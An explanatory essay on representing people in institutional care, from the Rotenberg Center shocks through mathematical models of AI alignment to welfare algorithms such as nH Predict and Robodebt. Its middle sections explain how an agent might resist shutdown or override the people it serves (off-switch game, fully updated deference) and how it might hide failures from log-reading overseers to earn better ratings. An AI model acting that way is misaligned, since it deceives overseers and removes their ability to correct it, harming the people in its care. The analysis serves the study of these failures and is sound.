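The Judge Rotenberg Center, a residential school and home for disabled people in Canton, Massachusetts, shows how hard it can be to decide who speaks for the people in care. Some of its residents hit their heads, bite themselves or attack others. The Center treats some of them with a device it designed, which gives a painful shock through electrodes on the skin. A staff member triggers the shock by remote control after behaviour that the resident's treatment plan forbids. When the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) considered the device in 2020, about fifty people were subject to it, and no other American facility used one.

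Many parents defend the shocks. They say that drugs left their children sedated, that other schools expelled or refused to take them, and that the shocks stopped injuries that could have blinded or killed them. Some have gone to court to keep the treatment. They have watched their children for decades and can compare their children's lives before and after the shocks.

Former residents have described what the shocks were like. Jennifer Msumba, who lived at the Center for about seven years, has said she lived in fear of them. In 2002 staff shocked Andre McCollins, a teenager, 31 times in one day after he didn't take off his coat, and a jury later saw a video of it. In 2007 a caller pretending to be a supervisor told staff to shock two residents for supposed misbehaviour that evening. The staff obeyed and shocked one of the residents 77 times.

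People who can describe the shocks in public may differ from the residents with the most severe disabilities, who can't, and parents did not feel the shocks. Neither group can simply represent a man who doesn't speak and who no longer hits his head. The Center counts such behaviour, and a falling count may mean that he is safer. But hitting his head may also have been his only way to show that his ear hurt or that he hated the place. If so, the shocks have stopped him showing it, much as paralysis did for the babies. The count would fall in either case, so to tell the difference, somebody from outside would have to look for other signs, such as his sleep, his weight, and whether he flinches when staff come near.

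Massachusetts requires a judge to approve the shocks for each resident, using substituted judgment. State rules have barred the treatment for new residents since 2011. The state has tried to end a 1987 settlement that protects the Center, but a judge ruled in 2018 that the state had not proved that the treatment fell outside accepted professional standards. The state's highest court upheld that decision in 2023.

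The FDA banned the shock devices for self-injury and aggression in 2020 because it found that they posed an unreasonable risk of physical and psychological harm. The next year a federal appeals court struck down the ban by two votes to one, ruling that the agency couldn't ban a device for one use and allow it for others. Congress gave the agency that power in December 2022, and the FDA proposed the ban again in March 2024. The ban still wasn't final by mid-2025, so the shocks remained lawful for residents with court approval.

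### Asking without the power to enforce

Everyone at the Rotenberg Center's hearings could speak, but the outcome of the dispute still depended on which judge, agency or legislature had the power to decide. Authority also seems to have mattered in Uganda. Raffler and colleagues think villagers didn't try to put pressure on clinic staff partly because villagers couldn't dismiss or fine them. Local health officials could discipline staff, and care improved nearly twice as much where they came to the meetings. The officials chose which meetings to attend, so they may have picked villages that would have done better anyway.

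Other experiments gave users some of that power. In Kenya, school committees of parents received training in assessing teachers and a say in whether to renew the contracts of teachers on short-term posts. Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues report that the pupils learned significantly more. They contrast this with a programme in India that taught parents to test their children's reading and share the results at village meetings, but changed neither the teachers' efforts nor how much the children learned. Guy Grossman and Kristin Michelitch gave Ugandan voters information about their local politicians' performance. The politicians did better afterwards, but only in constituencies where they might lose the next election.

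The Kenyan parents received training and power together, so the experiment can't show what either would have done alone. Power without information might not have helped much, since the Ugandan villagers without report cards asked for the wrong things. But it is hard to find a case where information from users alone produced a large and lasting change, apart from the first Ugandan trial. Nobody has managed to repeat that trial's result in a country with child mortality similar to Uganda's today.

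Asking alone would probably have helped most at places like Bethlem, where those in charge didn't know about the harm. It would hardly have persuaded an official like Scott, but answers that change nothing at the time can still be useful later if someone outside the institution keeps them. Records of yearly interviews with each child at Renmore, stored with a court rather than with the religious order or the Department, would have been much harder to lose than the inspector's missing report. They might not have persuaded the managers in 1969, but earlier interviews would have been on record when the next boy complained. People will only keep answering truthfully, though, if the staff can't punish them for it, and preventing that requires power over the staff.

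## What does the mathematics say about an AI that scores human welfare itself?

An AI agent here means a program that picks actions to raise a score. The score may come from a formula that a designer wrote, or from a second program that has learned to predict which results people prefer. A company might put such an agent in charge of a care home and score it on the residents' welfare. Asylums and schools harmed people partly because their figures left things out, and partly because the people inside had no power to stop the harm. Researchers have built small mathematical models of both problems. Their results are proven, so they hold without exception within the models, but it is uncertain how closely a real system resembles them.

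### A score that leaves something out

Suppose a residential home has 30 units of money and staff time to divide among food, safety and family contact, and its residents' welfare is ln(food) + ln(safety) + ln(family contact), where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithm makes each extra unit worth less than the one before, so a well-fed resident gains little from more food, while a resident who loses nearly all contact with her family loses a great deal. The AI's designer includes food and safety in the score because they are easy to measure, but leaves out family contact.

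| Food | Safety | Family contact | Score (food and safety) | Welfare (all three) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 14.5 | 14.5 | 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 14.95 | 14.95 | 0.1 | 5.41 | 3.11 |
| 14.995 | 14.995 | 0.01 | 5.42 | 0.81 |

The equal split in the first row is the best possible. Each later row has a higher score and lower welfare. The score can never pass 5.42, but welfare can keep falling, because the logarithm of a number decreases without limit as the number approaches zero.

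Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) proved in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* that this pattern holds generally under a few assumptions. Welfare rises with each of several things people care about. Resources are limited, so beyond some point more of one thing means less of another. The score counts only some of these things and rises with each one it counts. The agent keeps raising the score until it can go no higher.

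Their first theorem is that if this process settles, everything the score omits ends at its minimum. If any family contact were left, the agent could reduce it slightly, put the freed resources into food and raise the score, so the process could not have settled.

Leaving something out of the score need not be a disaster. If welfare were food plus safety plus contact, any split of the 30 units would give 30, and leaving out contact would do no harm. The second theorem gives the condition under which the omission is ruinous. Optimisation will eventually push welfare down to or below any given level, however low, whichever things the score includes and however the agent goes about its work, provided that the omitted thing can fall far enough. This holds exactly when, for every level of welfare, the possible states at or above that level form a compact set. Loosely, this means that going too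 far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns, together with some technical conditions, are enough to produce this. Under the theorem's conditions, the failure under pressure that Goodhart's law describes as a tendency of measures is certain.

The harm can be slow to appear. Suppose the care home starts with 5 units of food, 5 of safety and 20 of family contact. As the agent moves units out of contact, the score rises from 3.22 to 4.61 and welfare rises from 6.21 to 6.91, until the home has 10 units of each. After that, the score keeps rising but welfare falls, and it is back to its starting level when food and safety reach about 13.7 each. A company that ran a short trial would see both the score and welfare improve. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found the same rise and fall in welfare in a simulated system that ranks posts for readers. Its designers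 cared about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, variety and the well-being of the community, but the score included only two of them. Whichever two they chose, total utility ended below its starting point.

In a real home, something the score omits, such as family visits, may support what it counts. Relatives notice bruises, so an agent scored on injuries would have some reason to encourage visits. But if the score counts reported injuries, visits make it worse, and the agent has a reason to discourage them. Real managers are also weak optimisers. A superintendent who wanted a better recovery rate could stretch a definition but could not search thousands of ways to raise the rate.

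### Revising the score in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also proved that the loss can be prevented. One way is to make the agent keep everything the score omits exactly as it was, so that any rise in the score is also a rise in welfare. If the home starts with 4 units of food, 16 of safety and 10 of contact, and the agent may not touch contact, the best it can do is 10 units each of food and safety, which raises welfare from 6.46 to 6.91. This is difficult because someone has to protect a long list of things that nobody has written down. Researchers have tried penalising the agent for any large change to the world, but Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell expect that this will remain hard to do reliably.

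Another remedy is to let a person revise the score at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This alone guarantees nothing, because an agent might destroy a great deal of family contact for slightly more food, and a person who wants to be safe against that must switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore also assume that the agent wastes nothing, so whatever it takes from contact goes to food or safety.

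The paper then defines the sensitivity of each thing people care about as how much welfare would change if that thing received a little more of the shared resources. In the care home, sensitivity is 1 divided by the current amount. With 5 units of food, 5 of safety and 20 of contact, the sensitivities are 0.2, 0.2 and 0.05, so a score that counts food and safety counts the right things. With 14.5, 14.5 and 1, they are about 0.07, 0.07 and 1, so whoever revises the score should add family contact at once. If the score always counts the most sensitive things, and the agent changes the world slowly enough between revisions, welfare rises at every step until the omitted things matter as much as the counted ones. Combining both remedies leads to the best possible state.

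This proves that feedback works, but only if it comes from someone who knows what is scarcest at the moment, because the model assumes that the person revising the score sees everything. A resident with one unit of family contact knows what she lacks, but a manager who reads only the food and safety figures does not.

Limiting what the agent can do also helps. Starting from 5, 5 and 20, an agent that could move only ten units would stop at the best split, while one that could move eighteen would leave the residents worse off than before. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) proves a broader result of this kind for fixed objectives that judge an agent only by outcomes. An untrained robot falls over and lies there, useless but harmless, while an extremely capable robot with an arbitrary goal rearranges the world into something nobody wants. The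 paper defines a catastrophe as a result below a threshold between these two. Under the paper's conditions, almost any fixed objective leads a sufficiently capable agent to catastrophe unless the designer supplies an impractically large amount of information about what people value. Constraining the agent's capabilities by the right amount avoids this and gives valuable results.

The score can't be used to find the right amount, because it keeps rising after welfare has started to fall. The proof also assumes an agent that knows its environment and finds the best possible plan, which no existing system does. It concerns objectives based on outcomes, which Marklund and colleagues contrast with objectives based on the actions themselves, such as imitating what people do. A flat prohibition on locking residents in their rooms is closer to the second kind, since it applies however much locking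 them in would raise the score.

### Will the agent let anyone stop it?

Revising a score works only if the agent allows it. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked when an agent would have a reason to do so. Their agent tries to maximise a person's welfare but doesn't know exactly what is good for her. It can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let her stop it. The last option is deference, which means letting a human approve, correct or stop what the AI does.

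Suppose the care-home agent is considering moving a resident to another home. It estimates that the move is worth +10 to her with probability 0.7 and -20 with probability 0.3. If it moves her without asking, the average result is 0.7 × 10 - 0.3 × 20 = 1. If it doesn't move her, the result is 0. If it asks, and she judges correctly, she accepts a good move and refuses a bad one, so the average is 0.7 × 10 = 7.

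Asking is worth six points more than acting because her refusal carries information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that when the person always judges correctly, deferring is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the agent thinks the action could turn out either well or badly. If lightning sometimes hit the switch, the agent would have no such reason to leave it working, because lightning would strike regardless of whether the move is good.

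Suppose instead that the resident errs with probability *e*, whether the move is good or bad. Refusing a good move loses 10 and accepting a bad one loses 20, so her mistakes lose *e* × (0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 20) = 13*e* on average. Deferring is then worth 7 - 13*e*, which beats acting as long as *e* is below 6/13, or about 46 percent. If the agent believes she errs more often than that, it overrides her. The threshold falls quickly as the agent becomes more confident that the move is good.

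| Agent's confidence that the move is good | Value of acting at once | Value of asking someone who never errs | Agent overrides if it thinks she errs more than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 100% | 10 | 10 | 0% |

An agent that is sure of the value gains nothing by asking the person, and it loses something if she might answer wrongly. The result is the same when the agent is sure but wrong, because the calculation uses the agent's beliefs.

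Overriding a person's choice is sometimes right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch. They add that the argument clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because it depends on the ability to reason. But many benefactors believed that their patients and residents could not reason, and given that belief the formula would have favored overriding them. If a resident in fact errs 10 percent of the time, asking her is worth 5.7. An agent that assumes she errs 50 percent of the time calculates that asking is worth 0.5, so it moves her without asking and gets 1. Officials who assumed that patients complained at random made the same kind of mistake. An agent that doesn't ask also never hears the answers that could correct its estimate.

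The value of asking also depends on which kinds of errors a resident makes. A resident who refuses half of all good moves but every bad one is wrong about a third of the time, yet asking her is worth 0.7 × 0.5 × 10 = 3.5, compared with 1 for acting without asking. If she agrees to everything, asking is worth 1, the same as not asking, and if she refuses everything, it is worth 0. So before an agent dismisses somebody's judgement, it would need to know whether she reliably refuses what harms her, and a low score on a reasoning test doesn't establish that.

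Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also worked out a version where the agent's belief follows a bell curve and the person errs mostly when little is at stake. The advantage of deferring is then one product minus another. The first is the variance of the agent's belief times how strongly the person's consent responds to the action's true value. The second is the size of the action's expected value times the probability that she overrules the agent's best guess. Deferring therefore helps only if the agent is uncertain and the person's consent responds to the action's true value.

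A designer can't just make the agent as uncertain as possible, because an agent that knows nothing about what people want can't propose sensible actions. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from this uncertainty grew as they gave the agent more options.

Later work has mostly confirmed this pattern and shown how much it depends on the set-up. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) covers any beliefs and any pattern of human error, and finds that the agent's choice depends on only five statistics. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when the human is prone to error, the agent leaves its switch alone only if it is uncertain. Uncertainty isn't always enough, as the first row of the table shows for a resident who errs more than 46 percent of the time.

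*CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* examines three assumptions behind such results: the game happens once, the human is rational, and getting her feedback uses no resources. Small changes to any of them can produce an agent that resists correction. The third is the easiest to illustrate with the example. If asking takes staff time worth half a point, an agent that is 70 percent confident should still ask, because asking gains it up to six points. An agent that is 99 percent confident should not, because asking gains it at most 0.2 points.

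Even when both sides reason perfectly, the best agent may sometimes act without asking. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) contains an example, about deleting files, where this happens because the agent and the human each know something the other doesn't. Suppose an agent knows that one change to a resident's medicine is harmless, while another is dangerous if she has an allergy that only she knows about. If it can't tell her which change it is proposing, she may refuse both, so it does better to make the harmless change without asking and ask only about the other. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (2026) adds a penalty for asking and another for checking. In its off-switch case, the best agent never asks when it privately knows that its proposal is good. This is sensible if the agent's private knowledge is accurate, but an asylum doctor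 would also have said that he privately knew what was good for his patients.

### Fully updated deference

In the off-switch game, the agent can learn the value of its proposed action only by asking the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues noted this as a limitation. An agent with other sources of information might disable the switch, study those sources, and then decide whether to act.

The care-home agent shows why it might. Suppose it could find out for itself what the move is worth by giving up half a point, while keeping the resident from stopping it. It would then make the move only if it was good, and would average 7 - 0.5 = 6.5 points. Asking a resident who errs 10 percent of the time gives an average of 5.7, so even a modest error rate lets the agent score higher by studying her than by obeying her.

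Critics at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Eliezer Yudkowsky's organisation, developed this into a general objection, which the essay *updated deference* sets out. The objection concerns an agent that is unsure which of several descriptions of human values is correct, and believes that people know. When people reach for the off switch, the agent takes this as evidence that its current plan is wrong. If it lets them take over, they will do fairly well by the correct description, whichever that is. But it can do better by avoiding shutdown, watching people until it has learned all it can from them, and then pursuing the result more skilfully than they would. Once it is "fully updated" in this way, it has no further reason to defer. Because it can foresee this, it also has a reason to resist shutdown before it has learned anything.

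If the agent learned the truth, that might be acceptable. But a person has to write the rule it uses to turn observations into values, or design the process that produces the rule, and a mistake there could lead the agent to settle on the wrong values. Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) imagines an agent that has concluded that people want the universe filled with paperclips in their favourite colour. It is unsure only about the colour, so it asks, learns that the answer is red, and carries on. Goffman's psychiatrist, who treated complaints as symptoms, was in a similar position.

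One repair the essay considers is to make the agent believe that watching people will teach it nothing more. But if people's behaviour carries no information about what is good, the agent has no reason to obey them either. If some of the agent's uncertainty can never be resolved, it will average over the remaining possibilities and act as though the average were a fixed score.

In a reply to the post, Stuart Russell, who worked on the off-switch paper and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, objected that the paperclip agent could be certain of something so absurd only if its designers had given every other possibility a probability of zero. He added that if the agent's final values were slightly off, so that people got 99.9 percent of the benefit, they would still be far better off than by their own efforts. He also argued that continuing to watch can do harm, so an agent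 that blocks a train track while it gathers information should ask about that too.

Yudkowsky answered that an agent stops investigating when it expects to find no more useful evidence, which can happen long before it is certain of anything. He believes that any learning rule people can now state would end up far from human values, and that the finished system would not let anyone edit the rule. Alexander did not take a side, but he thought the disagreement came down to whether the agent could end up with a wrong model of human values that nobody could correct.

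The care home example supports Russell on one point. Suppose the agent thinks there is a 10 percent chance that family contact matters to residents as much as food and safety do, and a 90 percent chance that it doesn't matter at all. It then maximises expected welfare, which is ln(food) + ln(safety) + 0.1 × ln(family contact). This leaves about 1.4 units for contact, and if contact does matter, welfare is 5.68. If the agent puts the chance at 1 percent, welfare is 3.50. Both are worse than the 6.91 from an equal split, but an agent that gives the possibility no weight leaves nothing for contact, and welfare falls without limit. Even slight doubt about the score therefore prevents the worst outcome of the omitted-attribute theorem, as long as the thing people value is among the possibilities the agent considers. Yudkowsky worries that the agent won't consider it.

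Errors in that list of possibilities can also remove an agent's incentive to obey a shutdown command. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) constructs cases where this happens because of a programmer's mistake in the agent's model of human values. The off-switch game is based on CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns a person's goals from her actions. Carey argued for systems that would obey if one small, verified component worked, even when the rest of the model was wrong.

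The agent may also be unable to learn what a person wants from her behaviour, however long it watches. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) lists as one premise of this approach that human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about human preferences. But *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) proves that if a person's action is the best one under two different goals, an observer who merely infers goals from good actions can never become certain which goal she has. For example, a resident who sits quietly all day may be content, or she may want to leave and expect punishment if she tries. If both kinds of resident always sit quietly, an agent that starts out thinking the two equally likely will still think so after watching for a thousand days.

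Other approaches do not derive deference from uncertainty. In *The Oversight Game* (2025), an agent chooses between acting and asking while a human chooses between trusting and checking, and the agent's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned. In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi gives an agent five goals in strict order: defer to the human, keep the off switch usable, be truthful, have little impact on the world, and do the task. No gain on the task can outweigh a loss of deference, so the agent defers even when it is sure that the human is wrong. He proves that this works in the off-switch game, including versions with many steps and private information. The proof applies to agents that already have these goals, and getting a real system to have them is a separate problem.

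### Overseers who see only the log

Developers train many AI systems by reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare results and the system learns to produce the kind they prefer. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) examines what happens when those people see only part of what the system did. In its main example, an assistant installs software and a human reads the log. If an installation fails, the assistant can hide the error message. A human who sees no error may assume that nothing went wrong and so prefer the run where the assistant hid the failure.

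The same calculation applies to falls in the care home. Suppose a fall lowers a resident's welfare by 5 points, or by 6 if nobody records it, because she then goes untreated. An overseer rates each night from the log. If the log mentions a fall, she gives -5. If it is blank, she thinks it hides a fall with probability *p* and gives -6*p*. Hiding a fall therefore earns the agent a better rating whenever *p* is below 5/6, so her ratings teach it to record falls only if she suspects more than five blank logs in six. If she suspects one in five, a hidden fall gets -1.2 instead of -5, although the resident is worse off.

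Lang and colleagues call this failure "deceptive inflation". The overseer overestimates the system more than she would overestimate the best possible one, so the system looks better than the best one. A very suspicious overseer causes a different failure, "overjustification", where the system spends resources proving that it did well. For example, an agent in the care home might have carers write up every quiet hour when they could be sitting with residents. Lang and colleagues proved that at least one of these failures must occur when the overseer's ratings and her true interests favour different behaviour, provided that what happened fully determines what she sees.

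A developer can partly correct for what the overseer can't see if he knows exactly what she believes when she reads a given log. Even then, different sets of values may produce identical ratings, and no amount of feedback will distinguish them. For example, a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant suppressed error messages, so the ratings can't show how much she minds the suppression. Lang and colleagues tested such a correction on four tiny problems with a simulated human. It led to the best behaviour in three, though they attributed one of those successes to luck. They also proved that when no such ambiguity remains, small mistakes about the overseer's beliefs cause only small errors in the values the system infers. Other suggestions are to investigate some cases fully and to let overseers question the system, though nobody yet knows how to guarantee honest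 answers.

For simplicity, the model leaves out systems that tell the overseer what happened. Staff in custodial institutions reported to their overseers, so the model probably understates the problem for any agent that writes its own reports. A resident who fell knows it without reading the log. If she rated the night herself, she would give -6 for an unrecorded fall and -5 for a recorded one, and the agent would learn to record falls. Her ratings won't help if she is unable or afraid to speak.

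### Who holds the switch?

All these models have one "human", who sets the score, judges the results, holds the off switch and is the person whose welfare counts. In the institutions, different people filled these roles, and separating them changes the models' results. Suppose a manager holds the switch and approves every move to another home because each one saves him money, whether it is good or bad for the resident. If the agent always defers to him, the resident's average payoff is 1, the same as if the agent had asked nobody. It would be 7 if the agent asked her and she judged correctly.

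Stronger deference doesn't change this. An agent with Nayebi's ranking, working for Duncan Campbell Scott's department, would have let Scott correct it or switch it off at any time, but the ranking would not have required it to listen to the children.

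## Do today's AI systems already judge welfare without listening?

Insurers and government agencies already use software to estimate how much care people need or how much money they owe. These organizations choose what the software calculates and can change it, while patients and disabled people receive the results. Much of this software is simpler than anything people now call AI, and some is close to a spreadsheet, but it has been in use long enough to show what happens when people object.

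### Predicted days in a nursing home

Medicare Advantage plans are private alternatives to Medicare. The government pays the insurer a set amount for each member, so the insurer saves money when a member uses less care. Canadian residential schools were also paid per head, but while that gave the schools a reason to keep children in, it gives these insurers a reason to move patients out.

After a stroke or a bad fall, many older patients go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for some weeks of therapy. naviHealth, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group, uses a program called nH Predict to estimate how long each patient will need. *Refusal of Recovery* (2024), a report by the majority staff of the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes a 2019 printout that projected 16.6 days based on "similar patients". The patient's lawyer said that naviHealth denied further coverage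 on the 17th day. A forecast based on how long other people stayed doesn't show whether this patient can climb her own stairs. If some earlier patients left because their insurers had stopped paying, the forecast would treat their early departures as normal.

UnitedHealth says that nH Predict does not make coverage decisions. A spokesperson for its Optum division called it a guide for families and care providers, according to Becker's (*Judge denies UnitedHealth's bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case*). The Senate staff, however, cite press reports that the company gave reviewers performance goals that included closely following the algorithm's recommendations. If those reports are right, a person made each decision but had a reason to agree with the algorithm.

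The estate of Gene Lokken, a policyholder, and others sued in November 2023. A judge dismissed several claims but let the breach-of-contract claims proceed, because the company had stated in its own documents that physicians and clinical staff would make the decisions. In March 2026, the *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (US District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required the company to disclose how nH Predict works, whether it was meant to replace doctors' judgement, and what the company's AI review board had said about it. The order let the company withhold the data, rules and source code, so the patients' lawyers may learn what the algorithm was for without being able to test it. *Plaintiffs' Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) shows that the two sides were still arguing over pre-trial motions in August 2026. By then, no court had ruled on whether the algorithm did what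 the patients allege.

Patients can appeal when an insurer refuses care. HHS OIG's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026) counts the appeals over admission to skilled nursing facilities at 19 insurers in June 2024. The insurers denied 12 percent of requests. Patients and their doctors appealed 18 percent of the denials, and the insurers reversed 95 percent of those. naviHealth handled half of the requests and denied 14 percent of them, and insurers reversed 97 percent of its denials that were appealed. UnitedHealthcare says that nH Predict did not decide admissions, so these figures test the insurers' judgement of need rather than the algorithm.

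That makes 120 denials, about 22 appeals and about 20 reversals for every 1,000 requests. Patients didn't appeal the other 98 denials, and nobody knows how many of those were wrong. Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, so the 95 percent reversal rate can't be applied to the rest. But if even half of the unchallenged denials were mistaken, appeals corrected fewer than a third of the errors. For long-term care hospitals, insurers reversed only 36 percent of appealed denials, according to HHS OIG's *The Three Largest Medicare Advantage Organizations Denied Requests for Long-Term Acute Care*.

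In emails from December 2022 and January 2023, UnitedHealthcare employees discussed using machine learning to identify cases likely to be appealed, with the stated aim of making the correct decision earlier. Senate staff suspected that the effort targeted likely appeals rather than wrongful denials in general. The emails record only a discussion, but such a system could make appeals unreliable as feedback. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that an insurer would wrongly deny 100 patients, 20 of whom would appeal. If it identifies those 20 in advance and approves them, it receives no appeals and its record looks perfect, while the other 80 still go without care.

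UnitedHealthcare denied 1.4 percent of requests for admission to skilled nursing facilities in 2019 and 12.6 percent in 2022. Outsiders still know little about what happens after admission. In the summer of 2026, Senators Blumenthal and Hawley asked the three largest insurers how many patients appeal when coverage of a stay ends, how many win, and how many of those who win soon get another notice ending coverage. The questions appear in *Blumenthal & Hawley Press Medicare Advantage Insurers About Refusal of Care*, published by Blumenthal's office, along with a complaint that insurers don't have to report such data comprehensively.

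### Home care in Idaho and Arkansas

Idaho pays for care at home so that adults with developmental disabilities don't have to live in an institution. Each year an assessor asks about needs such as eating, toileting and mobility and ticks boxes on a form, and software turns the ticks into a budget. For one participant, the software started from $24,476.75, subtracted $3,190.68 for her age and added $8,881.87 for her living situation, before further adjustments.

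The US District Court for the District of Idaho examined this tool in its *Memorandum Decision and Order* (2016). The state could use only 733 of the 3,512 records it started with, because the rest had errors or gaps. Its staff estimated that the tool set the budget too low for 10 to 15 percent of participants. The state answered that the average participant spent less than the budget allowed, which didn't help the hundreds who needed more. It had never checked how many people had too little. A manager testified that lawyers had advised the state not to test or improve the tool during the lawsuit, so the complaint delayed a correction.

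Participants could once ask a person to reconsider the budget the software had set, and 62 percent of reconsidered budgets went up. The software's overall error rate was probably lower, since people with the clearest cases probably asked first, but each increase showed the state that the software could be wrong. The state then abolished reconsideration. Participants could still appeal, but they had to show that their "health and safety" required more money, and nobody had defined that phrase in writing. The hearing officer could not change a budget. Participants could not use the assessor's scoring booklet at the hearing, partly because its publisher wanted to protect the copyright, though a few points could change a budget by thousands of dollars.

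At least 859 participants had no guardian and lived with no close relative. When a lawyer asked how the state made sure these people's appeals were filed, the manager answered, "I'm not aware that we do anything." The judge ruled that the tool and the appeals process violated participants' right to due process. An earlier injunction had already restored the plaintiffs' budgets to their pre-July 2011 levels, and the court later extended the injunction to everyone in the programme.

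The ruling did not lead to a good replacement. In 2023 another judge refused to let the state withhold the manual for a tool it was considering, saying that the ban "defies logic" (quoted in ACLU of Idaho's *Judge Rules Against Idaho Medicaid Program* (2023)). The ACLU of Idaho, whose lawyers represent the participants, reports in *K.W. v. Armstrong* that the state settled in 2016 but has still not introduced a fair system, and that the court appointed a special master in 2024 to speed up the process.

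Arkansas made a similar change in January 2016. Until then, nurses had visited disabled people at home and used their discretion to decide how many hours of help each one needed. An algorithm called Resource Utilization Groups (RUGs) took over that decision. Ethel Jacobs, a bedridden 90-year-old with advanced dementia and a feeding tube, went from 46 hours a week to 35. The change cut hours for 47 percent of participants, according to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Federal judge orders DHS to stop benefit cuts* (2016). Seven people who sued in 2017 had lost an average of 43 percent of their services. Their lawyers reported in Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Seven individuals with disabilities continue the legal fight* (2017) that clients had gone without meals and sat in their own waste.

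The state made the change partly because two nurses might award different hours to people with the same needs. Arkansas Department of Human Services' *Court Ordered Information* explains that the federal government also approved the programme on the understanding that the state would use an objective tool. Some participants gained hours. But a rule that treats everyone alike can still be wrong about everyone with a particular condition. *The Verge* reported in 2018 that the software had miscoded cerebral palsy, which affected hundreds of people and mostly lowered their hours.

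Participants had little chance of finding such an error themselves. According to Legal Aid of Arkansas' *ARChoices—Fighting the 4,000 Cuts*, senior officials testified that they did not understand the algorithm. About 100 people asked the lawyers for help in a year, a small share of the thousands who had lost hours.

In May 2018 a state judge barred Arkansas from using the algorithm until it adopted a proper rule. He ruled on the inadequate public notice, not on whether the hours were right, so the state could in principle have kept the same formula and given better notice. Its next system was simpler but found 30 percent of participants ineligible for any care, according to *Medicaid Home-Based Care*, an account by the lawyers who won the first case. The state often cut people off before they could appeal. In 2023 it settled a lawsuit over this for $460,000 and agreed to improve the programme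 for all of its roughly 11,000 participants (Legal Aid of Arkansas' *Three disabled Arkansans obtain historic settlement and program improvements* (2023)).

People in both states could see that something had gone wrong because they remembered how much help they had received the year before. Someone who joined after the change had no earlier hours to compare with. If software had set everyone's hours from the start, the same errors would have caused the same missed meals, but no one would have seen their hours cut.

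### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran at full scale from 2016 to 2019, calculated debts rather than needs. It took a person's yearly income from tax records and spread it evenly over 26 fortnights. If the result was higher than the income they had reported while receiving benefits, the system treated them as overpaid.

Suppose a student earned A$13,000 in six months, then lost her job and correctly reported no income while she claimed benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives A$500 for every fortnight, including those when she earned nothing. She would then have to prove her real income, perhaps with payslips from an employer that had closed years earlier. The calculation is accurate only for people whose income never changes, and the income of people who move on and off benefits usually does.

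Those in charge had warnings from the start. The social services department's own lawyers had doubted in 2014 that averaging was lawful. In 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled that an average could not prove a debt. The department neither challenged his rulings nor changed the scheme, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so one person's successful appeal did not help the next. The government conceded in November 2019, when Deanna Amato took her case to the federal court. By then it had unlawfully claimed about A$1.76 billion from some 433,000 people. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal". The scheme is closer to Scott's department than to the matron at Bethlem, because the people who ran it had been warned.

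None of these four systems held anyone in custody, but some left people as dependent on the institution that judged them as asylum patients were on the asylum.

| System | Could people get the help elsewhere? | Could they see how it reached the figure? | What changed it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nH Predict | Partly, by changing insurer, but usually too late for the current stay | No | Nothing yet, except in individual appeals |
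| Idaho's budget tool | No | Only in part | A federal court |
| Arkansas's RUGs | No | Hardly, since officials could not explain it | A state court, on public notice |
| Robodebt | No | Not clearly | A federal court case that the government conceded |

The Idaho and Arkansas systems come closest to custody. The people they scored lived at home but needed someone to feed, wash or move them, and a cut in that help could force them into a nursing home. Robodebt is the furthest from custody, because its targets could organise, talk to journalists and vote. Stopping it still took more than three years and a court case.

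### Guessing life satisfaction

A language model can estimate how satisfied someone is with her life from a description of her, without an assessor or questionnaire. In *Large Language Models Predict Human Well-being*, Pataranutaporn, Powdthavee and colleagues (2025) tested this using data from 64,000 people in 64 countries who had rated their life satisfaction for the World Values Survey. They gave four models facts about each person, such as age, income, health, job and country, and compared the models' estimates with people's own ratings.

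On a ten-point scale, the language models' estimates were off by 1.57 to 1.80 points on average, while an ordinary statistical regression was off by 1.37. The regression had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to other people's answers in the same survey, but this also means that the better estimate came from a method that began by asking people. All the methods were least accurate for people at the ends of the scale, as expected when estimates stay near the middle. This problem was worse for the language models, especially for the least satisfied people, whom a welfare system most needs to find.

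The models also misjudged what affects people's satisfaction. People who felt they had little freedom over their lives were a good deal less satisfied, but all four models gave this too little weight. They overestimated how much poor health and unemployment lowered satisfaction. A model with both errors would tend to overrate what a resident of an institution loses through illness and underrate what she loses by being locked in.

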